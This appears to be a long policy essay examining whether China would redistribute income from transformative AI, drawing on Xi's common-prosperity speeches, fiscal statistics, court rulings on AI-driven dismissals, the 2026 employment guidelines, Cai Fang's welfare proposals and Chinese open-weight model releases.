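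If AI replaced most workers, most households would earn very little from wages and would depend almost entirely on secondary distribution through taxes and transfers. Cai's call for more redistribution carries some official weight because Qiushi published it, but the finance ministry doesn't have to act on it.

### The warning against welfarism

In the August speech, Xi told officials not to make promises they could not keep, because China was still much less developed than rich countries. He then said that even when China was more developed and had more money, it must "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". *Full Text* (Xi 2021), a translation by the business magazine Caixin, has slightly different wording but contains the same statement about the future.

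If AI made sharing cheap, Xi might still limit benefits, because he said he would oppose any he considered excessive even once China could afford them.

Xi put more weight on cost in a second speech, in December 2021. Xi (2022), in *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development*, argued that populist governments in Latin America had supported "lazy people" with high benefits until public finances could no longer support them. He said that benefits are hard to cut once people have them, and that welfarism that "exceeds one's ability" is unsustainable. Abundance would resolve much of this concern about cost, but not the complaint about laziness, which Xi made in both speeches.

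The August warning is still weaker evidence about transformative AI than it first appears. Xi was probably thinking of a China about as rich as today's developed countries, where most adults would still have jobs, not an economy 100 times larger in which machines did the work. He also gave no figure for what counts as excessive, and a payment that would strain today's budget might be modest after AI had multiplied output. Nor does it make much sense to call people idle when there is no work for them. In the same speech, Xi called for higher basic pensions and minimum allowances, and said the government must deal with the harm new technology was doing to jobs and incomes.

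But Xi also listed hard work as the first principle of common prosperity and warned against "lying flat", slang for opting out of the competition to get ahead. A leader who thinks work is good for people might respond to mass unemployment by creating jobs that nobody needs or requiring people to attend training in return for an allowance.

Xi may also object to some forms of payment more than others. He wants households to earn more from homes, rural land and financial assets, and didn't suggest that such income makes people lazy. Shares in AI companies might therefore be more acceptable to him than a monthly allowance, even if both paid the same amount.

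### What followed the speeches

Technology companies responded first. Within days of the August speech, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, promised 50 billion yuan for common prosperity, on top of 50 billion it had already pledged to social projects. The online retailer Alibaba, which regulators had fined 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market power, soon promised 100 billion yuan by 2025. In December, after the largest companies had made their pledges, Xi said charity should be voluntary and nobody should pressure companies into "forced donations".

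Together the pledges came to less than 0.2 percent of one year's GDP, and the companies planned to spend the money over several years, partly on projects related to their own business. The Party can get large sums from technology companies quickly without passing a law, which would be useful if a few companies earned most of the income from AI. In 2021, however, it used this power mainly to bring the companies under control, and the campaign created no regular payment to households.

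The government also named Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, as a demonstration zone for common prosperity. This fits Wang and Yang's finding that Chinese trials usually take place in richer areas. A program that Zhejiang can afford may be too expensive for a poor inland province.

One scheme in Zhejiang helped poor families acquire shares in joint projects. In an online discussion that the political scientist Mary Gallagher opened in early 2023, the China scholar Mike Gow reports that 10,600 families earned a total of 17.2 million yuan from it in the first year, or about 1,600 yuan per family. Gow notes that some Marxists see the welfare state as a way to keep capitalism going, and he expects common prosperity to rely more on new forms of ownership than on benefits. The scheme is a small example of how people could receive income from assets without working, though the families first needed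 help to get the shares.

A tax on homes would have been a more direct way to redistribute wealth, because housing is the main asset of most Chinese families and rich families often own several homes. Shanghai and Chongqing have taxed some homes since 2011. In October 2021 the legislature authorized wider trials, as Xi had proposed, but in March 2022 the finance ministry said that conditions were not right to expand them that year. House prices were falling, and a new tax could have pushed them down further. The expansion then stalled. Delaying the tax was reasonable during a housing slump, but the government had also put it off during the long boom before.

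The childcare subsidy of 2025 is better evidence for the development argument. The government pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, regardless of income or employment. The monthly amount, 300 yuan, is nearly twice the minimum rural pension. The central government set aside about 90 billion yuan for the first year, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. The subsidy shows that the government will give cash to everyone in a large group despite Xi's dislike of welfarism. But yearly births had fallen by about half since 2016, and the government wants more children partly because it expects to need them as workers.

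### Taxes and benefits compared with other countries

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in The Korea Times in August 2026, puts China's public social spending at around 10 percent of GDP, less than half the OECD average. Such spending normally includes pensions, health care and unemployment benefits but not schools. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because most OECD members are rich and poorer countries tend to spend less. CGD's *Fiscal Policy and Income Distribution in China* (2020) compares China with other large middle-income countries, using 2013 data. Relative to the economy, China's taxes and public spending were larger than those of Indonesia and Mexico but smaller than those of Brazil, Russia and South Africa.

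China also collects little from the taxes that fall most heavily on rich people. Personal income tax made up 6 percent of China's tax revenue in 2022, compared with an OECD average of 24 percent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics in Asia and the Pacific 2024*. Total tax revenue, including social insurance contributions, was 20.1 percent of GDP, compared with 34 percent in the OECD.

Taxes other than social insurance contributions fell from 18.7 percent of GDP in 2012, when Xi took power, to 13.8 percent in 2022. Large refunds of value-added tax lowered the 2022 figure, but the share had already fallen to about 15 percent in 2021. In the discussion that Gallagher opened, the tax scholar Wei Cui calls these tax cuts a major reversal. Cui also doubts that Xi deserves credit for a new era of redistribution, and points out that the government under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had proposed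 universal social insurance and larger transfers to pay for health care and schools. Some of the programs that reduced inequality under Xi began under Hu.

Income tax cuts under Xi also helped people who were already better off than most. A reform that took full effect in 2019 raised the amount people could earn before paying the tax. Most Chinese people already earned too little to pay it, so many of those who benefited had above-average incomes. Caixin's *China's New Income Tax Regime Will Do Less to Reduce Inequality* (2019) reported a projection by the economists Zhan Peng and Li Shi that the reform would make the tax less effective at reducing inequality.

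Revenue from individual income tax has recently grown much faster than household income, rising 11.5 percent in 2025 and 12 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Tax Revenue Outpaces Income Growth* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it overtook consumption tax to become the third-largest tax. Officials gave a strong stock market as one of the main reasons, according to Caixin's *China’s Individual Income Tax Revenue Climbs on Stock Rally and Sector Recovery* (2026). The state can therefore collect more from people with investments when their incomes rise, which would be useful if AI moved income from workers to owners.

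Social insurance contributions are a more serious problem. They made up 33.5 percent of China's tax revenue in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends in Asia and the Pacific* (2026), and employers and workers pay most of them out of wages. If AI replaced workers, contributions would fall just as more people needed support. The government would have to find another source of revenue, such as a tax on AI companies' profits.

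Economists measure how much a government redistributes by comparing the Gini index before and after taxes and public spending. The table combines estimates from CGD, *How Redistributive Is Fiscal Policy in China* (Montalva Talledo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024), and Cai's article.

| Country or group | Fall in the Gini index (points) | Spending included |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2013 data | 8 | Cash, schools and health care |
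| China, 2018 data | 10.3 | Cash, schools and health care |
| Chile | 8 | Cash, schools and health care |
| Brazil | 11 | Cash, schools and health care |
| Russia | 17 | Cash, schools and health care |
| Poland | 24 | Cash, schools and health care |
| OECD average | 14.9 | Cash only |

China redistributes about as much as a typical upper-middle-income country. The gap with rich countries is wider than the table suggests. The OECD average leaves out free schooling and health care, while Montalva Talledo and colleagues find that these services account for most of China's reduction in inequality. Schooling and health care also make workers more productive. Cash benefits, the weaker part of the Chinese system, would matter most to people without jobs.

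Taxes and benefits also did little for many people in the countryside. CGD reports that in 2013 pensions added 11 percent to urban residents' incomes but only 3 percent to rural residents' incomes. Using a poverty line of $5.50 a day, taxes pushed more rural people into poverty than benefits lifted out of it, although the very poorest still gained. These figures predate most of the campaign against rural poverty.

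### Whether investment still comes first

In a March 2026 lecture, the economist Li Shi gave a bleak account of progress since then. Zhu and Jia (2026) published an English version in May in *Common Prosperity, Without Illusions*. In Li's surveys, household income grew by about 8 percent a year from 2013 to 2018 but by less than 5 percent a year from 2018 to 2023. The income of the poorest tenth grew by less than 2 percent a year in the second period, which included the pandemic. Wealth inequality kept rising, from a Gini index of 45 in 1995 to more than 70 in 2023. In 2021, the year of Xi's speeches, around 300 million people still had incomes below 1,000 yuan a month.

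Li also points out that households receive a smaller share of national income after redistribution than before it. They pay more in taxes and contributions than they get back in cash, though this calculation probably leaves out much of the value of public services.

Li wants China to "invest in people" through education, health care and higher incomes for poor families, and to give people more freedom. He argues that this would make growth faster as well as fairer, because educated people produce more and have new ideas. That is a strong argument today, but it would be much weaker if AI could produce and invent more cheaply than people.

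The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes both social and industrial goals. Seven of the draft's 20 main indicators concern jobs, income, education, health, care and life expectancy, according to Xinhua's *China to advance common prosperity for all during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026). According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), a senior planning official said household consumption should become a significantly larger part of the economy. The planners also want research spending to grow by at least 7 percent a year, and they give high priority to AI and advanced manufacturing.

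In *China's Dual Economy*, Garcia Herrero argues that the government still puts industry first and that weak welfare is part of its strategy. Families save heavily because they can't rely on the state to pay for illness and old age. Controls on moving money abroad keep most of those savings in Chinese banks, which pay little interest and can lend cheaply to the industries the government favors. On this account, better welfare would leave less money for competing with the United States, so leaders have a reason to avoid it.

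This fits Xi's remarks and the tax cuts, but the evidence that leaders planned it is weaker. By Cai's figures, households' share of national disposable income rose from 55.5 percent in 2008 to 61.2 percent in 2023, which one would not expect if the government were determined to hold that share down. Officials' career incentives could produce much the same result without a plan. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies, says incentive systems have driven too much investment into a few sectors.

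The government has been slow to expand social protection, though doing so could help both growth and poor families. The IMF's *2025 China Article IV Consultation Press Conference* (2025) advised China to put social protection first and cut back public investment and support for selected industries. It estimated that higher social spending and hukou reform could raise consumption by up to 3 percent of GDP. Two months later, the IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) welcomed the steps China had taken but called them modest relative to the problem. If leaders hold back even when sharing would help the economy, lack of money is probably not the only obstacle, and AI wealth might not remove the others.

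Frey gives another practical reason for the Party to spend more, which is that workers accept new technology more readily if losing a job does not make them destitute. He cites research on the Industrial Revolution by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, who found that English counties with more generous poor relief had fewer riots. This could persuade a government that wants to introduce AI quickly, but the reason would weaken once workers could no longer block it.

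David Bulman, who also took part in Gallagher's discussion, is more optimistic. He argues that redistribution has gone further than critics recognize, and his main examples are the anti-poverty campaign and the transfer of state-company shares to pension funds. He blames tight budgets for the lack of major announcements in 2022. He expects continued progress because common prosperity would help China manage an aging population and excess saving. On this reading, China is slowly building a welfare state that state companies help to finance.

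### State companies as a source of AI income for households

The state owns most of China's large banks, power companies and telecom operators. These companies could profit from AI even if private companies built the best systems, because data centers need loans, electricity and networks. The state could also buy or demand shares in the AI companies. As an owner, it could order them to pay larger dividends without designing a new tax. Xi said in August 2021 that the public sector has an important role in advancing common prosperity.

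The pension transfers are a first test of this idea. Under a policy from 2017, state companies give part of their shares to social security funds. By early 2021, 93 companies under the central government had handed over shares worth 1.7 trillion yuan, according to the political scientist Mark Frazier in the same discussion. But the funds can spend only the dividends. A leading Chinese pension expert put these at 20 billion yuan in 2021, which is 0.4 percent of the 5 trillion yuan that China spent on pensions for retired urban company employees.

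At the same dividend rate, more shares would help but would not cover those pensions. State-company shares had a market value of 76 trillion yuan in 2021. If the funds had owned all of them, they would have collected about 900 billion yuan in dividends, less than a fifth of the pensions. AI could make the dividends many times larger. Companies could also pay out more of their present profits, but Frazier reports that the companies fiercely resist the idea that old people have a claim on their assets. Managers argue that their companies already pay taxes and contribute to social insurance like any other employer.

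Public ownership has not guaranteed the public a share of the profits. From 1994 to 2007, the state let its companies keep their after-tax profits, and they reinvested much of the money, even though Chinese law described them throughout as the property of the whole people. For AI profits to reach households, the companies would have to pay them out, and the government would have to spend the money on citizens instead of on weapons or new industries.

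Citizens would have little say in either decision. Wu Guoguang, another participant in the discussion, notes that the Party promises to improve the lives of people with low and middle incomes while firmly limiting their say in who gets what. State ownership would make it easier for a leader either to share AI profits or to keep them for other plans.

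## Chinese policy on sharing the gains from AI, 2024 to 2026

China's government has started to respond to the threat that AI poses to jobs. Between 2024 and 2026 it mostly tried to keep people in work, by discouraging employers from replacing them with AI and by helping them find other jobs. Some Chinese economists have proposed paying people whether or not they work, but the government has not adopted their proposals.

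### A dispute over robotaxis

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in Wuhan. In late June a local taxi company published a letter about its drivers' falling incomes. The company spent most of the letter blaming ride-hailing apps, but readers paid more attention to the passages on robotaxis, where it accused technology companies of taking drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. A couple of weeks later, a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about jobs became a top topic on Chinese social media.

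Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told him this dispute changed how officials thought about unemployment. He also heard that drivers had held a kind of strike, booking robotaxis and canceling at the last minute until the service stopped working, but he could find no record of it. If the strike happened, it would help explain why a brief online argument had such a large effect, because the Party watches closely for collective action.

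Jobs were already a sensitive subject. The official youth unemployment rate reached 21.3 percent in mid-2023, and the statistics bureau then stopped publishing it for several months while it changed the method. Even by the new method, the rate was 18.9 percent in August 2025, according to *China on AI Job Loss* (Stephen G.). In September 2024 the Central Committee and the State Council told officials to respond to AI's effect on employment (Zhou 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*).

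Sheehan has twice asked about a dozen Chinese specialists, who advise on government rules and company policy, to rank seven AI risks over the coming decade by how much each worried them. In early 2024, before the Wuhan dispute, they ranked the risk to jobs sixth. In early 2026 they ranked it second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five.

Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific. With so few people, the choice of participants could move jobs up or down several places, and some participants may not have said what they really thought. Still, the change matches official documents from the same period. But the rankings can't show why the specialists were worried, for example whether they feared that families would become poor or that those families would protest.

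Sheehan thinks officials at first worried little about AI's effect on jobs because most Chinese people had come through 45 years of economic upheaval richer and in better jobs, and leaders expected AI to have a similar effect. If he is right, the same record that is used to argue the Party would share AI's gains made it slower to prepare for a technology that might not create enough new jobs.

### AI Plus and the falling value of labor

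In August 2025 the State Council published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through almost every part of the economy. It set targets for the use of new AI devices, agents and similar applications of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030 (国务院, 2025, in Chinese). It also wrote that all the people should share in the results of AI development, but set no numerical target for that.

The plan directed officials to assess the risk that AI applications pose to employment and to steer innovation toward fields that create more jobs. A couple of months later, a standards group finalized guidance on assessing this risk for generative AI. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, though Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators often start with vague rules and tighten them later. For example, they first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021 but didn't settle the details until 2025.

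In September 2025, a revised national framework on AI safety warned that as capital, technology and data become more important, "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and demand for traditional labor falls sharply. The 2024 version was much less blunt, mentioning only that AI was changing traditional views on employment.

The new wording is very close to the premise of the labor-dependence objection. Chinese officials evidently know that AI could make workers less valuable, but they listed this as a danger and did not suggest that the state should therefore do less for workers.

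### Two dismissed workers

China's Labor Contract Law allows an employer to end a worker's contract, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Companies that replaced workers with AI have claimed that the technology was such a change.

On 26 December 2025 Beijing's labor bureau published an arbitration case that rejected this claim. The worker had collected map data by hand since July 2009, and in early 2024 the employer moved the work to AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The arbitrators ruled that a major change must be one the employer could neither foresee nor control, such as a natural disaster or a change in government policy. This company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not make the worker bear the risk. It had to pay 791,815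 yuan (about $114,000). The arbitration authority added that employers in this position should first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or offering a transfer.

A court in Hangzhou, a center of the AI industry, published a similar ruling on 28 April 2026. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes the case. Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, at 25,000 yuan a month. He checked the output of AI models and filtered out illegal or private content. When AI took over this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan.

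Zhou asked for more and won in arbitration. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in the district court and on appeal. The appeal court held that replacing a worker with AI was not a major change like a merger or a relocation, and that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform. It also found the 40 percent pay cut unreasonable. The company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. Since this is less than the original offer and Zhou had claimed additional compensation, it was probably added to that offer.

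These rulings make replacing a worker more expensive but do not prevent it. Even if Zhou's employer had to pay both sums, the total of about 570,000 yuan is less than two years of his salary. A company that expected to avoid paying that salary for a decade would still save money.

Other employers can avoid the rule by leaving posts empty when people resign, hiring on short contracts or using agency workers. Stephen G. adds that enforcement of Chinese labor law has often been weak, and that some workers avoid arbitration because they fear a record of it will deter future employers. Sheehan shared these doubts until a friend told him that workers often bring such cases and win.

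Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* reports that the Hangzhou court also noted that Zhou's employer was not downsizing or in financial difficulty. A company that lost its customers to a more automated competitor might therefore have a lawful reason to dismiss people. A rule about dismissals also does not help young people whom companies never hire because AI does the work.

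### Employment and wage plans

In January 2026, China's labor ministry said it would issue a national policy document on AI and jobs, according to the Hunan government's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The five-year plan approved in March included a short passage on the subject.

On 17 June the State Council issued an "employment-first" plan for 2026 to 2030. *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan* (Huang, 2026) reports that its priorities include protecting jobs in labor-intensive industries, creating AI-related ones, and helping workers change careers. The official text, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), links employment to the country's lasting stability and rules out large-scale unemployment. It also requires officials to find work for at least one person in every household where nobody has a job. Local governments already apply a similar rule to poor families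 instead of giving them dibao. The plan's requirement would be impossible to meet if there were too few jobs.

In July the labor ministry followed with a wage plan, promising to promote collective bargaining in private companies, adjust minimum wages and direct more pay to frontline workers, according to *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions* (Li, 2026). These changes could give workers a larger share of the gains from AI, but only as long as employers still hired them.

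### The guidelines of October 2026

The State Council's general office published the promised document on AI and jobs on 23 October 2026. It sets out 18 tasks in six areas, including creating jobs, training workers, monitoring unemployment and improving social security (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the plan as a shift from responding after layoffs to trying to limit displacement in advance.

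The full Chinese text, available in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), contains few firm obligations.

| Measure | Who has to act | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks of AI projects that need market-access review and could displace many workers | Officials | Required |
| Assess job risks of other AI projects | Officials | According to local circumstances |
| Pay unemployment insurance on time and in full | Officials | Required, for people who already qualify |
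| Offer displaced workers advice, training and job placement | Officials | Required, under existing eligibility rules |
| Use AI cautiously in labor-intensive industries | Officials | General instruction with no numerical limit |
| Warn workers in advance and help them change jobs | Companies | Encouraged |
| Create a buffer period before unemployment | Companies | Encouraged |

Even the required assessment may have little effect. If a project would destroy many jobs, the State Council said that the relevant departments should arrange help for the workers, but not that officials should reject the project. It also told officials to favor AI in dangerous jobs and in jobs that employers struggle to fill, where fewer people would lose out.

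The guidelines name several sources of money for businesses, including special loans to help qualifying companies keep or add staff and state investment funds to support AI firms. They create no new fund or benefit for displaced workers, and no new tax to pay for one. Officials must pay unemployment insurance, but only to people who are insured, which excludes most migrant workers and graduates who have never had a job.

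The State Council also wrote that China should use the gains from AI to protect employment and improve people's lives, but did not specify an amount. Its instructions on income distribution mainly concern pay for AI specialists and skilled workers.

The central government has paid to support displaced workers before. While shrinking the coal industry between 2016 and 2020, it committed 100 billion yuan to help an estimated 1.3 million miners, or about 77,000 yuan each. In the mining city of Wuhai, this money helped state companies pay for early retirement, severance and overdue wages. The local government also attracted chemical companies that hired some of the miners, and nobody is known to have petitioned the authorities.

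Stephen G., who describes this case, doubts that local governments could repeat it for AI, because many are now in debt and some struggle to pay their staff. Paying 77,000 yuan each to 100 million workers would cost 7.7 trillion yuan, about 5.5 percent of China's 2025 GDP. If AI replaced that many people, the economy might have grown enough to afford the payments, but the government would first have to collect the money from whoever was earning it.

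### Cai Fang's proposals

On 19 June 2026, two days after the employment plan, the economist Cai Fang proposed a much larger change in a front-page article in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Qiushi had published Cai's article on inequality six months earlier. Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* translates the Study Times article.

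Cai wants welfare systems to lower their eligibility thresholds and cover more people. In Cai's argument, a system with limited money may need to tie benefits to contributions and check carefully who qualifies. But if AI can make almost any skill obsolete, nobody can say which degree or training course will keep a person employed, and it becomes harder to tell who needs help.

His proposals include an equal, unconditional basic pension for all older people, including those who had paid no contributions. He would raise minimum wages toward living wages. He also suggests that China could draw on the idea of a universal basic income to expand dibao and make it more generous. He does not propose paying a basic income to everyone, and he wants the system to become more inclusive only gradually and within limits. In another article, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he recommends reforms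 to welfare and hukou.

None of these proposals is government policy. The October guidelines encourage gig workers and the self-employed to join the contributory pension scheme for urban employees, but they contain no unconditional pension. The Party School's decision to publish Cai's article shows that a prominent economist can argue for such payments in public. It does not show that Xi, who dislikes welfarism, agrees.

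Paying everyone in China a basic income of 632 yuan a month, the dibao line in rural Heilongjiang, would cost about 10.6 trillion yuan a year, or 7.6 percent of current GDP. In an economy ten times as large, the same payment would cost less than 1 percent of GDP.

Cai expects AI to displace both office and manual workers on a large scale, but thinks it could eventually create more jobs than it destroys, so he is not planning for a world without work. In his view, companies benefit immediately from replacing workers, while the benefits of creating jobs go to society as a whole and take longer to arrive. He wants the government to correct this with laws and incentives.

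At the legislature's annual meeting in 2025, Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the state-run trade union federation, pointed to foreign practices that China could copy, including an additional tax of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits and a limit on how many workers in the same position a company could replace. Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFLYTEK, proposed special insurance against job losses caused by AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The October guidelines include a similar buffer period, but companies can ignore it.

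### Does a weak safety net slow AI down?

In The Korea Times, Carl Benedikt Frey argues that China has had to slow the spread of AI because it can't cushion the people who lose their jobs. He cites the Hangzhou ruling, state media's criticism of AI layoffs, and reports that regulators stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles in 2026 after many robotaxis in Wuhan failed at once.

Frey argues that a powerful state can most easily push new technology through and suppress objectors when people expect to gain later. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions while industrializing, but they were also creating factory jobs and raising living standards. In China, AI threatens educated young people just as growth is slowing and good jobs are becoming harder to find. China designed its unemployment insurance for temporary downturns, and only a relatively small share of jobless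 people receive it. On this account, the government protects existing jobs because it has little else to offer.

Frey prefers the Danish system, in which companies can dismiss workers fairly easily but the state pays generous benefits and helps people retrain. If China built something similar, it could introduce AI faster and with less resistance.

The evidence that China has slowed its adoption of AI is weak. Regulators may have stopped the robotaxi licenses for safety reasons alone, and the two legal cases concerned one worker each. The government has kept its ambitious targets for AI adoption, and by the end of 2025 more than 30 percent of the larger manufacturers were using AI. 北京日报's *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026), a commentary in Beijing's official newspaper, says that softening the effect on jobs does not mean slowing the rollout of AI. Frey's argument may still explain why officials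 want companies to keep their workers, even if it exaggerates how much they would slow AI adoption to achieve this.

### Concern for workers or fear of unrest

Leaders might protect jobs because they care about citizens, fear unrest or still need workers. The measures of 2024 to 2026, like the reform-era record, therefore do little to distinguish these motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who care about citizens had a 95 percent chance of adopting such measures, and leaders who act only out of fear of unrest had an 85 percent chance. Someone who had thought the two kinds of leader equally likely would, after seeing the measures, raise the probability that the leaders care from 50 percent to about 53 percent (95 ÷ 180).

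Fear of unrest is certainly part of the explanation. In 中国教育报's *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a professor at Renmin University warns that unchecked replacement of workers would cause unemployment that society could not bear and provoke great resistance to development. Sheehan finds that the Party worries about public anxiety as well as job losses. In one article, the official Science and Technology Daily told online platforms to stop warning people that they would fall behind if they didn't use AI.

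Public anger has also led to improvements for workers. In 2020 a magazine article caused an outcry by reporting that delivery apps set such tight deadlines that drivers broke traffic rules to meet them. The next year the government told the platforms to loosen the deadlines and ensure that drivers earned at least the minimum wage. This shows that the Party can respond to workers without elections, but the drivers had strong public sympathy and did work that millions of customers relied on.

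More encouragingly, the government acted on AI before mass unemployment began, whereas it greatly expanded dibao only after laid-off workers had protested for years. Some officials and scholars are asking who will own the gains. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, has discussed "Engels' pause", the decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution when output grew much faster than wages. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wang blames the economic relations around technology, not the technology itself, and wants society to share the benefits.

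So far, though, the state has asked employers to bear most of the cost. Sheehan doubts that companies with many competitors could keep paying workers replaced by machines, although China's dominance of many supply chains might ease the competitive pressure. He expects the rules to delay the problem rather than solve it. Transformative AI would make the rules much less useful, because a new company that ran on AI from the start would have no workers to protect and could take business from companies that had to keep theirs.

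An unconditional pension like the one Cai proposes would be better evidence of concern for citizens. Much of the money would go to old farmers, whose work brings the state almost nothing and who seldom protest. Making healthy but jobless people eligible for dibao would also be evidence, particularly if the government did it in a year with little unrest.

### Sharing AI with other countries

Chinese companies already give some of their AI technology away to the rest of the world. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish many of their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run those models without paying the companies. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets people change it and sell products based on it.

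The government supports this approach. The English translation of the State Council's AI Plus plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, particularly emphasizes open-source AI, and the plan lists global cooperation among its main fields. But the government also expects open-source AI to help China itself, and in the October guidelines it treats open-source communities as a way to create start-ups and jobs.

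The companies also have commercial reasons to share their models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that sharing models earns respect and helps attract talented people, and that keeping them secret gives only temporary protection from competitors. Alibaba can earn money by renting out computers to run its models. Free models also help Chinese companies win users from better-known American ones. Because American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, the companies also benefit when foreign users run the models on their own chips.

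A hospital in Kenya that uses a free Chinese model benefits whatever the developer's motive for releasing it. The hospital can keep its copy, so published weights are harder to take back than a monthly payment. But the developer can withhold the weights of its next model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. The Chinese government, which has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, could also forbid releases. Most of the reasons for openness apply to companies that are trying to catch up, and would be weaker for a country with a decisive lead.

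Access to a model also does not guarantee a share of the income it produces. Running transformative AI on a large scale would take data centers and a great deal of electricity, which poor countries lack. If Chinese companies owned most of the data centers and robots, they could publish every model they made and still receive most of the profits.

China's official pledges mainly concern training and access. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors. That September China promised ten training courses and seminars, mostly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

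These offers could help countries that American companies and aid programs have neglected. They could also win China allies at the UN, customers for its technology and influence over international rules. The sums are small, and China has not promised other countries any part of its income from AI.

China's spending on foreign aid gives some idea of what such a promise might be worth. From 2013 to 2018 China gave 270 billion yuan by its own count, or roughly 0.06 percent of GDP, and about half of it was in loans. If China gave the same share of an economy ten times its present size, the total would be about 120 yuan ($18) a year for each person outside China.
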